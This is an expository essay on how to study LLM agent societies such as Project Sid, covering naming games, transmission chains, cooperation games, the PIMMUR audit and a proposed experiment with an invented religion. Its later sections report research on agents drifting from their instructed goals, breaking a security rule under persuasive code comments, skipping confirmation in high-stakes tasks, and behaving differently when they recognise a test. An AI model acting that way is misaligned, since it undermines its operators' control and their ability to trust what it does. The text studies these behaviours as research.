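A run of Sid or Emergence World takes hours or days, and so much happens that it is hard to tell which event mattered. Other researchers use simpler agents that do little except pick letters, retell stories or share out points, which lets the researchers run dozens of groups and change one detail at a time. These experiments cannot show how a farmer or a priest would behave, but they are far better at showing how much a group's shared habits come from the model, the wording of a prompt or luck.

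### Agreeing on a letter

A convention is an arbitrary habit that everyone in a group shares, such as greeting people with a handshake. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how language-model agents form conventions by having them play a naming game. The software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50. An agent's prompt contains the rules, its last five interactions and its score over them, but does not mention that it belongs to a group.

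The main experiments used groups of 24 copies of one model. Each of two versions of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, played in 40 groups, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 27 and the older Llama 2 in 20. At first the agents' choices seldom matched. Then one letter became more common, and soon all the agents were using it, within about 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed in about as many rounds.

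In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept their letter after 99.4 percent of matches and switched after 97.3 percent of mismatches. A letter with a small lead produces more matches, so its users stay with it while others switch to it. The whole group can therefore settle on one letter without any agent aiming for group-wide agreement.

With dozens of groups per model, Ashery and colleagues could also measure how often each letter won. The estimates are rough, since with forty groups, a letter that wins half of them has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. But the letters clearly did not have equal chances. In some cases the model was biased toward one letter. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A from the start, and their groups settled on A.

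Other favorites appeared only after the agents had played. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time in its first interaction and 48.7 percent in its second, neither detectably different from an even split. By the third interaction the figure was 56.3 percent. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time, so the model reacted to the two letters differently once it had a history.

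This weakens one of the easiest checks on Sid, which is to ask a fresh copy of GPT-4o what jobs or pastimes suit a village. The answers would show any biases the model starts with, but not those that emerge after a few conversations. A fashion could therefore spread through a town because of the model's biases even if it never appears in those answers.

### How many stubborn agents it takes

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always chose the other letter. Similar experiments with people suggest that about 25 percent of a group is enough to change its convention.

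For the models, the share of stubborn agents needed to change a group's letter ranged from 2 to 67 percent. With Llama 3, one stubborn agent in a group of 48 was enough, while with Llama 2 the stubborn agents had to outnumber the rest two to one. The letter that usually won from a fresh start was also harder to replace. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter abandoned it without any stubborn agents.

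Sid's priests were a committed minority too, at least outside Meadowbrook, but a threshold from the naming game is a poor standard for judging their numbers. The threshold depends on the model and on what the minority is trying to replace, and Ashery and colleagues did not test GPT-4o. Naming-game agents also lose points whenever they fail to match, whereas a villager lost nothing by ignoring the Flying Spaghetti Monster and could mention it without giving up any other interest.

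The naming game also shows that a habit can last in a group without lastingly changing its members. Once a group has agreed on a letter, it usually keeps it indefinitely. But each agent remembers only five interactions, so five meetings with partners who use a different letter would erase all trace of the old habit from its memory. The convention survives because the agents keep reminding one another of it. Sid's agents had longer memories and could have retained more as individuals, but a fashion that lasted for an hour in Clearwater doesn't show that they did.

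### Have the models met this game before?

In *Emergent LLM Behaviors Are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg objected to the study. They argue that the models recognize the game and recall its outcome, so the models' agreement looks the same as memorization. Researchers have written about naming games for decades, and a model trained on their papers may have learned how the game ends.

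*The PIMMUR Principles* gives this some support. For that audit, researchers showed each simulation's prompts to five language models and asked which social phenomenon the experiment studied. The naming game failed, meaning at least three of the five models identified it.

The three researchers behind the naming game published a reply the same year. They accepted that contamination from training data is a serious concern and can spoil some experiments, but argued that it does not rule out studying how a population organizes itself. They pointed to the results that differ from model to model.

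The objection is strong against any claim that the agents discovered the value of coordination, since they probably knew about it already and the prompt rewarded them for it. It is much weaker against the results about particular letters. A driver may know that everyone should keep to the same side of the road without knowing whether that side is the left or the right. Llama 3.1 could not have learned from the older literature to react differently to two mirror-image histories of Q and M, nor could a Llama 3 group have learned from it to give way to one stubborn agent.

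Sid's results can be divided the same way. GPT-4o's training explains why villagers knew what a priest was and how to behave at a religious gathering, but not why one villager took up Pastafarianism and a neighbor did not.

A disguised version of the game would test the objection further. The agents could be cooks who choose a spice and earn tips when their choices go together. Researchers would first check that models shown the new prompt could not name the experiment. If the groups still converged at the same speed, recognizing the game would not explain the convergence.

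### Stories and languages passed down a line

In a transmission chain, one agent retells a text, the next agent sees only that version and retells it, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Because the researchers decide who hears from whom, agents cannot seek out others who resemble them. In Sid they could, which was one of the main difficulties in interpreting the spread of ideas between towns.

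In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), 50 agents without personalities passed along a story. The story stayed the same for long stretches, with bursts of rewriting in between. This preliminary result comes from one chain, but it suggests that a theme in Woodhaven or Clearwater could spread suddenly without any special cause.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues (2024) used chains to look for attractors. An attractor is a stable form that different versions converge on because everyone who retells them makes the same kinds of change. Suppose GPT-4o makes every sermon it repeats slightly friendlier. After ten retellings, a stern sermon from Hilltop and a silly one from Riverbend might sound much alike, even though no villager preferred friendly sermons and they spread no faster than others. The similarity would come from attraction rather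 than selection or random drift. Perez and colleagues found that attraction was stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom.

The wording of the instruction can also affect whether a message survives. An earlier telephone experiment had told agents to pass a message on "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated it with 20 texts and 100 chains of 15 agents per condition. Without that phrase, the messages moved away from the originals significantly faster, so the fidelity in the first experiment was largely due to agents following the instruction.

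Changes are easier to trace in an invented language than in sermons. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), models used made-up words to describe pictures that differed in shape, color and number. The first generation started with a random vocabulary, and each later generation learned only part of the language before using it. This favors words that follow a rule, because a learner can work them out without having seen them.

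One of the languages printed in the paper has such rules. Words for the second shape begin with "gin", and words for groups of three end in "pitite", so three of the second shape is "ginupitite". The word is the same whether the objects are green, blue or orange, so the language has mostly lost the ability to express color. No model could have picked up "ginupitite" from its training data, so a later agent that uses it must have got it from the language it was taught or built it from that language's rules. For the same reason, Altera's priests would have been easier to study if they had preached a religion with a made-up name and customs.

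### Generosity over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, added selection. Their agents played a donor game, in which each started with 10 units of a resource and took turns giving and receiving. The recipient got double what the donor gave up. A group grows rich if everyone is generous, but each agent does best by accepting gifts and giving nothing, unless others respond to its stinginess by giving it less. Donors therefore saw information about how the recipient had behaved before.

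At the end of each generation, the better-scoring half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the others and wrote their own strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Receiving in the last round gave agents an unfair advantage, so some would have survived because of the schedule. To prevent this, the researchers ran each generation's game twice, with every agent receiving last in one of the two, and averaged the scores.

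According to Pilgrim and colleagues' summary of the results, cooperation rose over ten generations among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The rules were the same in each case, so whether agents became more cooperative depended on which model the researchers used. The decline with GPT-4o also makes Altera's pro-social prompting look more important, although sharing points with strangers is very different from living in a village.

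Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the rise may not have come from selection. Each new agent writes a fresh strategy, and Claude may tend to make strategies kinder whenever it rewrites them, regardless of which agents survive, which would be another example of an attractor. For this reason, they included a comparison group with random survival and copying in their own market experiment.

They also did not tell their agents the market's rules. Vallinder and Hughes's agents were told that the best-performing half would survive, so an agent could plan around that rule. A group might then improve mostly because its members planned ahead, rather than because they inherited good strategies.

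In both experiments, the population can change a lot while each agent changes little. Generous agents replace mean ones, or the reverse, and the difference is in the text that newcomers receive or write at the start.

### Six principles and four reruns

*The PIMMUR Principles* proposes six principles for simulations of human group behavior: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. The September 2026 version audits 576 simulations from 350 papers. Only 14 met all six, and the reported failure rate is 91.1 percent.

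The 91.1 percent appears to cover about 157 simulations, not all 576, of which 14 would be only 2.4 percent. Many papers publish only some of their prompts or none, and the audit excludes missing ratings from its percentages. The auditors suspect that researchers who leave out details are hiding failures more often than successes, so they treat their compliance rates as upper limits.

The audit also reran five published experiments, including the telephone game, after fixing what it describes as flaws. In one, 30 agents talked about the news for 20 rounds after two of them had received a false story. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, which means favoring information that fits existing beliefs. At the end, 56.1 percent of agents believed the false story with that instruction, compared with 32.8 percent without it. Agents without the instruction often wanted independent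 confirmation before believing the story.

Each condition had 18 runs, three for each of six news stories, and the gap remained when the researchers reworded the prompts slightly. The instruction evidently caused a good part of the result, but not all of it, since about a third of the agents still believed the story.

A second rerun concerned social balance, the idea that groups of three settle into stable patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". The original prompts told each agent who liked whom. In the rerun, agents had personalities and had to infer the relationships from conversation. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 percent, with 640 runs per condition. When the prompts stated the relationships, agents often mentioned the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory in their reasoning, so they had identified the theory being tested.

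The audit concludes that balance largely disappears when the labels are hidden, but its results can be read in other ways. If balance requires both members of each pair to agree on whether they are friends, only 5 of the 64 possible arrangements (7.8 percent) are balanced. The researchers started ten runs from each arrangement, so by this definition 7.8 percent of the groups started out balanced. Even with the labels hidden, more than four times as many were balanced at the end.

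That remaining balance need not involve any reasoning about enemies and friends. A group in which everyone likes everyone counts as balanced. There are six opinions in a group of three, and if each is favorable with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all six are favorable is p⁶:

0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61 and 0.84⁶ ≈ 0.35

If agents liked 92 percent of their companions in the original and 84 percent in the rerun, with no tendency toward balance, they would produce almost exactly the reported figures. The rerun also measured relationships differently, because software had to classify each agent's written description of another as positive or negative. Counting the balanced groups that contained enemies would show whether the agents tended toward balance.

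In the herd-behavior rerun, agents changed their answers less often when they had to learn others' opinions through conversation instead of reading a list of them. In the last rerun, removing artificial cues strengthened the original result instead of weakening it. Researchers had claimed that a few agents become very popular, as on real social networks, when newcomers can see how many friends everyone has. In the audit's April 2026 version, hiding those numbers and letting the agents talk brought the pattern closer to data from Twitter.

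### Applying the principles to Sid

The audit prints individual ratings for 39 papers, but *Project Sid* is not one of them. The ratings in the next table come from applying the audit's definitions to Altera's experiments.

| Principle | Requirement | Sid |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or values | Met for friendships and the 500-agent run; not for jobs |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do or write | Met |
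| Memory | Earlier events can affect later behavior | Met |
| Minimal control | Prompts do not steer agents toward the expected result | Not met for jobs or taxes; for religion, depends on the claim |
| Unawareness | Most models shown the prompts cannot name the phenomenon | Not tested |
| Realism | Claims about human societies rest on human data | Not met, where Altera makes such claims |

Sid does well on interaction and memory, which many simpler simulations lack. Its agents talked, traded and got in each other's way in a shared world, and they kept their notes from one hour to the next. The job experiment fails on profile because its agents all shared one trait text, but varied personalities would have spoiled a test of whether identical agents take different roles. The audit acknowledges that deliberately simple simulations remain useful for isolating causes.

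Under the audit, an instruction violates minimal control if the simulation would still run without it but the effect might disappear. The most blatant line in Sid's job prompt, a ban in capital letters on becoming a builder, is fairly harmless by this test, because removing it would add one more occupation and the agents could still specialize. The less conspicuous instruction to keep an unfinished goal is a violation, since deleting it might remove the stable careers that Altera reported. The tax experiment's request for feedback also fails, because it prompted agents to suggest changes before anyone had complained.

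Trait text by itself does not count against Sid. Language models that helped with the audit often flagged assigned personalities as steering, but the human experts saw them as a normal way to create a varied population. These judgments are partly subjective, and the audit reports only moderate confidence in its findings on minimal control, compared with high confidence for the other five principles. Nona's laziness is acceptable in a village of mixed characters, but it would be a problem if Altera had claimed that Nona became lazy there.

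The same goes for the priests. In the audit's fake-news rerun, two of the 30 agents started with the false story, a larger share than Sid's 20 priests among 500. Planting an idea is a fair way to study how it spreads, but it can't show how religions begin. Altera also ordered the priests to preach the doctrine. Priests who knew it but had no such orders would have been a better counterpart to the agents in the fake-news experiment.

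Nobody appears to have tested Sid's prompts for unawareness, meaning whether the agents can guess the experiment's purpose, though testing the ones Altera printed would take only minutes. The tax prompts would probably give the purpose away. It may have been harder to guess in the 500-agent run, where the villagers had many other things to do. Unawareness matters even if the researcher has no interest in humans. An agent that recognizes a test of civic behavior may pay its taxes because that seems to be expected, then behave differently where nothing resembles a test, so its behavior would not carry over as a disposition does.

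Smallville, the Stanford town of 25 agents, meets all six principles. The researchers gave its agents biographies and relationships, and gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party to see whether word would spread. A sound simulation can therefore use a long, detailed prompt. A prompt is a problem when it already contains the behavior that the researchers report as a discovery.

### Checking a simulation against what it stands for

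Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed this kind of research in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* They argue that the central difficulty is validation, or checking that a simulation behaves like what it is meant to represent. Many studies rely on people's impressions of whether the agents seem believable. Language models can meet that standard easily because they are trained largely to imitate human writing. They add that the models are opaque, so even when a simulation matches reality, researchers may not be able to tell why.

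How much this matters for Sid depends on whether a claim is about people or about the agents. Altera would need data on people to conclude that those in crowded towns develop more fashions than those in the countryside. Any company that sells forecasts based on simulated customers or voters would also need such data. But if the claim is that agents running on GPT-4o pay a tax when the law in their prompt requires it, the claim is about the agents, and it doesn't matter whether humans would have paid.

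Part of the criticism applies whether the subjects are people or programs, because a measure has to capture what it is named for. Altera's count of converts needs to be checked against some separate sign of conversion, which human data would not provide.

Comparing agents with human data is less informative when the model may have read the data. A simulated town that reproduces a famous sociological finding could be repeating what the model read in training, as Barrie and Törnberg suspect happened in the naming game. Findings published after the model's training ended would make a fairer test, as would any result where the models behave differently from people in published studies. The naming game produced one such result. People seem to need about a quarter of a group to overturn a convention, while the models needed anything from one agent in 48 to two-thirds of the group. That should discourage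 anyone hoping to use the agents as stand-ins for people, but it is among the experiment's most useful results for studying the agents themselves.

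## A test that could tell the explanations apart

A better version of Sid's religion experiment would use an invented faith that is absent from the models' training data. This faith, Ostrelism, could teach that everything dug out of the ground is on loan, so followers must bury every seventh ore they mine. Burying ore is a useful custom to study because the agent gives up something it could use, and few villagers would do it for any reason other than the faith.

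Before they start, researchers should check how often villagers bury ore without having heard of Ostrelism. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how false answers spread through group discussions. They kept only questions for which a model had given the chosen false answer in at most 5 percent of trials before the discussion. By the same rule, if more than 5 percent of villagers bury ore without having heard of Ostrelism, researchers should give the religion a more unusual custom.

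### Three kinds of village

The study would need 60 separate villages of 25 agents, with 20 villages in each of three conditions. In the doctrine villages, two agents are Ostrelite priests with the same trait text as Sid's priest Norman, except for the religion's name and teachings. In the neutral villages, two agents have equally insistent trait text about clouds. The villages without priests have two ordinary villagers instead.

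The villages without priests show how often agents bury ore on their own. The neutral villages show the effect of living with two neighbors who talk constantly, which might make agents mine less or become more agreeable whatever the subject. If burying is common only in the doctrine villages, the content of the preaching caused it.

Running sixty villages for 50 minutes would take 1,250 agent-hours, the same as Altera's single run of 500 agents for two and a half hours. Researchers could run them longer if the religion spread slowly.

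To keep personalities from distorting the comparison, researchers could randomly sort them into 20 groups and test each group in all three kinds of village. A group with many obedient characters would then affect each kind equally.

### After the priests have gone

At the end of each run, researchers would save every listener and test copies of it for ten minutes in new worlds without priests. Each copy would be alone, because converts living together could keep reminding one another of the custom. The researchers would also replace its social goal with a neutral one, such as exploring and gathering items.

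Researchers would leave some copies' memories intact and delete every memory of Ostrelism and its priests from others. They would also observe how newcomers with different trait text behave, then copy listeners' memories into those newcomers. The table shows what each explanation predicts for listeners from the doctrine villages.

| Explanation | In the village | Alone, with a neutral goal | Alone, without memories of Ostrelism | Newcomer with copied memories |
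|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | Says the name but buries nothing | Buries nothing | Buries nothing | Buries nothing |
| Followed instructions | Buries ore | Stops | Buries nothing | Buries nothing |
| Changed memory | Buries ore | Continues | Stops | Buries ore |
| Chance | No consistent gap between kinds of village | No consistent gap | No consistent gap | No consistent gap |

In the neutral villages and those without priests, all the explanations except chance predict almost no burying.

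The real result would probably be a mixture. Suppose listeners bury 10 percent of their ore in the village and 4 percent when alone with a neutral goal. Without their memories of Ostrelism they bury 1 percent, the same as in villages without priests. The share of the effect that depends on memory is then

(4 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 1/3

The other two-thirds would have come from the priests, the neighbors or the old goal.

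Researchers would learn more by deleting only the memories of Ostrelism than by deleting every memory, especially if they compared the result with that of deleting an equal number of unrelated memories. A complete wipe would only confirm that the software works, because, as Tallam points out, it restores the starting behavior by construction. If a listener still buried ore after the selective deletion, traces of the custom would have to be somewhere else, perhaps in a note about keeping a hole beside the mine.

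The newcomers need a comparison too. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the effect of biased memories by taking the rate of bad choices with those memories and subtracting the rate with neutral ones. Similarly, if newcomers buried 9 percent of their ore with memories from a doctrine village and 1 percent with memories from a neutral village, the content of the memories would account for 8 of the 9 percentage points. *PersistBench* (2026) describes a related check, in which researchers randomly swapped memories among 50 test cases to confirm that the content of the memories was causing models to fail.

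*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* shows that copying tests are practical. Swapping either memories or personas between agents moved the recipient's questionnaire answers about 60 percent of the way toward the donor's.

The same researchers also restarted a running world after swapping two agents' memories and recent conversations. One of the two, Leonard, regularly exchanged messages with an agent called Mary. In an unaltered copy of the world, Mary sent Leonard 574 messages over the next day. After the swap, she sent none to the agent that still had Leonard's persona and began writing to the one with his memories. Because the recent conversations were swapped too, this test can't show whether the stored memories were enough to redirect Mary's messages. The Ostrelism study should therefore copy only the memories.

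A changed disposition should also carry over to situations the priests never mentioned. If the priests preach only about ore, researchers can give the copies clay to dig and see whether the copies bury every seventh piece. Agents do sometimes extend a lesson. *The Memory Trap* (Liang and Fernández Fisac, 2026) found that agents with memory that were asked to skip confirmation during minor coding chores also skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks.

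### Private questions and seven diamonds

Researchers should privately question saved copies of the agents before the run, every ten minutes during it, and afterward. Asking the running agents about Ostrelism might introduce them to it. An open question would work best, such as "What, if anything, should people do with what they dig up?"

Privacy can affect the answers. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes asking agents what they "TRULY" thought of a policy and promising that nobody else would see the answer. The agents got that question before any discussion, and the prompt didn't include the group's history. In the village study, the prompts for the later questions would have to include each agent's memories, or the answers could not reflect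 anything the agent had learned.

Huang and colleagues compared private and public answers in groups of ten agents that discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. When three agents kept arguing for the same false answer, the others gave it privately in 51.6 percent of turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7 percent. Without those three, 0.6 percent of agents ended up with the false answer. Altera's keyword counts could therefore have missed agents that privately held a belief, as well as including some that didn't hold it.

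But private answers aren't a perfect guide to belief either. Huang and colleagues left the last five rounds of discussion in the prompt, so the agents could still see the false answer. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines models' internal activity and reports that an agent can give in to a majority while still representing its original premise. For Ostrelism, the most important questions are those researchers ask once the priests are gone and their recent messages are out of the prompt.

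Researchers should also give the agents a choice in which following the religion means giving up something they need. In Minecraft, diamond leggings take seven diamonds. An agent that needs the leggings and has just dug up seven diamonds can make them only by ignoring Ostrelism. If it praises the religion and then makes the leggings, it has learned to repeat the religion's words without adopting its custom.

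A model's choices can also change when its stated beliefs barely do. Geng and colleagues measured both in models that did web research on political topics. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 1.7 percent of cases, and its choices of action in 9.9 percent.

An agent would count as an Ostrelite only while its recent answers and choices fit the religion. It could convert, lose interest and convert again, so the number of followers could fall as well as rise.

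The game's records show how much ore each agent buried, but someone has to interpret the private answers. Huang and colleagues had a second language model relabel 200 answers, and 87.5 percent of its labels matched the first model's. But two models may share a bias. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) notes that human annotators tended to find less drift than language models did. People should therefore label a random sample of the answers without knowing which kind of village each came from.

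### What tests of single agents have achieved

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. Researchers have measured it in single agents using baselines, repeated runs and scores based on actions, none of which Project Sid's religion experiment had.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with the goal of either maximizing profit or minimizing emissions. News stories and emails then argued for the opposite goal. The drift score compares the share of the budget that an agent invested in suitable stocks with and without this pressure:

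drift = share without pressure − share with pressure

An agent that invests 80 percent of its budget suitably at first and 60 percent under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. Over 20 pairs of runs, models with a plainly worded profit goal averaged between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly.

The score has a similar weakness to Altera's convert count. Arike and colleagues set negative results to zero before averaging, so random variation can only add to the measured drift. If an agent had no tendency to drift, but the difference between its paired runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average score would still be about 0.04. That is far too small to explain scores above 0.5, but it could be mistaken for the effect of a weak religion, so the village study should keep negative differences.

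In a harder version, agents pursued profit temporarily and then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading for profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the earlier trading with meaningless text of the same length, and most agents drifted much less. When they replaced only the agents' past replies with random sentences, drift grew with the number of replies. Agents seemed to be continuing the pattern of their own earlier behavior, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

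An Ostrelite with 50 similar notes about burying ore might keep burying it for the same reason. Researchers could test this by condensing the notes into one paragraph and copying that into a newcomer. If the newcomer still buried ore, the repetition would not have been necessary for the behavior.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models, which hardly drifted under pressure. But some drifted when they took over a portfolio and its history from GPT-4o mini, which had been drifting for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal. Menon and colleagues could detect this return because their score could fall back to zero.

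They also ran a test close to the one missing for Sid's farmers, replacing the goal in an agent's prompt after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched to the new one. Behavior can therefore outlast the instruction that started it, but the agents' prompts still contained their earlier trades, so this doesn't establish that their dispositions had changed.

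Models also drift more easily in some directions than others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks and a rule to follow, with or without code comments arguing against it. When the rule favored efficiency and the comments favored security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the rule to breaking it in all ten runs by the ninth task. Agents were much less likely to abandon a rule that favored security.

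Ostrelism might spread because models are already inclined to favor giving something back to the earth. Priests in an extra set of villages could preach the opposite, that followers must never return anything to the ground. If their listeners left holes open as readily as the original priests' listeners buried ore, that inclination would not explain the religion's success.

### Counting villages and publishing the records

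Researchers should calculate one average for each village and compare the villages that share a cast. If preaching made no difference, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of the doctrine village having more burying in at least 15 of the 20 casts. They should also show every village's result, because an average across villages would hide the role of luck if, for example, the religion spread to nearly everyone in eight villages and nobody in the other 12.

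Twenty villages of each kind is slightly more than the 17 runs needed to detect a difference of one standard deviation. With only a handful, the test could miss a real effect. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* could no longer reliably detect the tendency of certain pairs to re-form when it analyzed only five of its ten worlds at a time.

They should also write down their predictions before the first run, including which measure matters most. The best choice is probably how much clay the newcomers bury, because it tests both whether the lesson survives copying and whether it carries over. With ten independent measures and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent, and researchers who chose their main result afterward could easily pick a false alarm.

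An openly available model would let others repeat the work on exactly the same weights, whereas companies can update hosted models without notice. The researchers should also publish the prompts, logs and saved agents, so that outsiders could delete different memories from the same Ostrelites and see what happened.

### Whether a religion needs a crowd

Villages of 25 may be too small for some of the effects that interested Altera. *Project Sid* claims that some patterns in its 50-agent friendship network could not have appeared in smaller groups. A religion might likewise need hundreds of followers to split into sects or survive among people who had never met a priest.

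Agents may also guess a study's purpose more easily in a small world. In the January 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles*, five language models identified the experiment from its prompts in 47.6 percent of cases. The few simulations that met all six principles typically had large worlds with many possible actions, which hid what the researchers were testing.

Researchers can test the effect of group size by varying it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) ran the same models alone and in teams of nine, typically about 30 times per condition. When building a tool to identify patients with sepsis, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about 59 percentage points lower on safety as a team than alone. For Ostrelism, researchers could compare villages of 25, 100 and 400 agents with the same amount of space per agent.

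Researchers would have to decide how many priests to put in each village. If the number rose with the size of the village, from 2 to 8 to 32, villagers would hear about as much preaching in each one, so differences would come from the size of the community. If every village had two priests, most villagers in the largest could learn the religion only from converts, which would test whether converts can spread it on their own.

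Each 400-agent world would cost as much as 16 small villages, so researchers might start with four or five and look only for large effects. If Ostrelism lasted longer in the large settlements, but memories copied from them did no better in the memory tests than those from small villages, constant reminders from the crowd were probably sustaining the custom. If the copied memories also did better, living in a larger society had changed the agents more.
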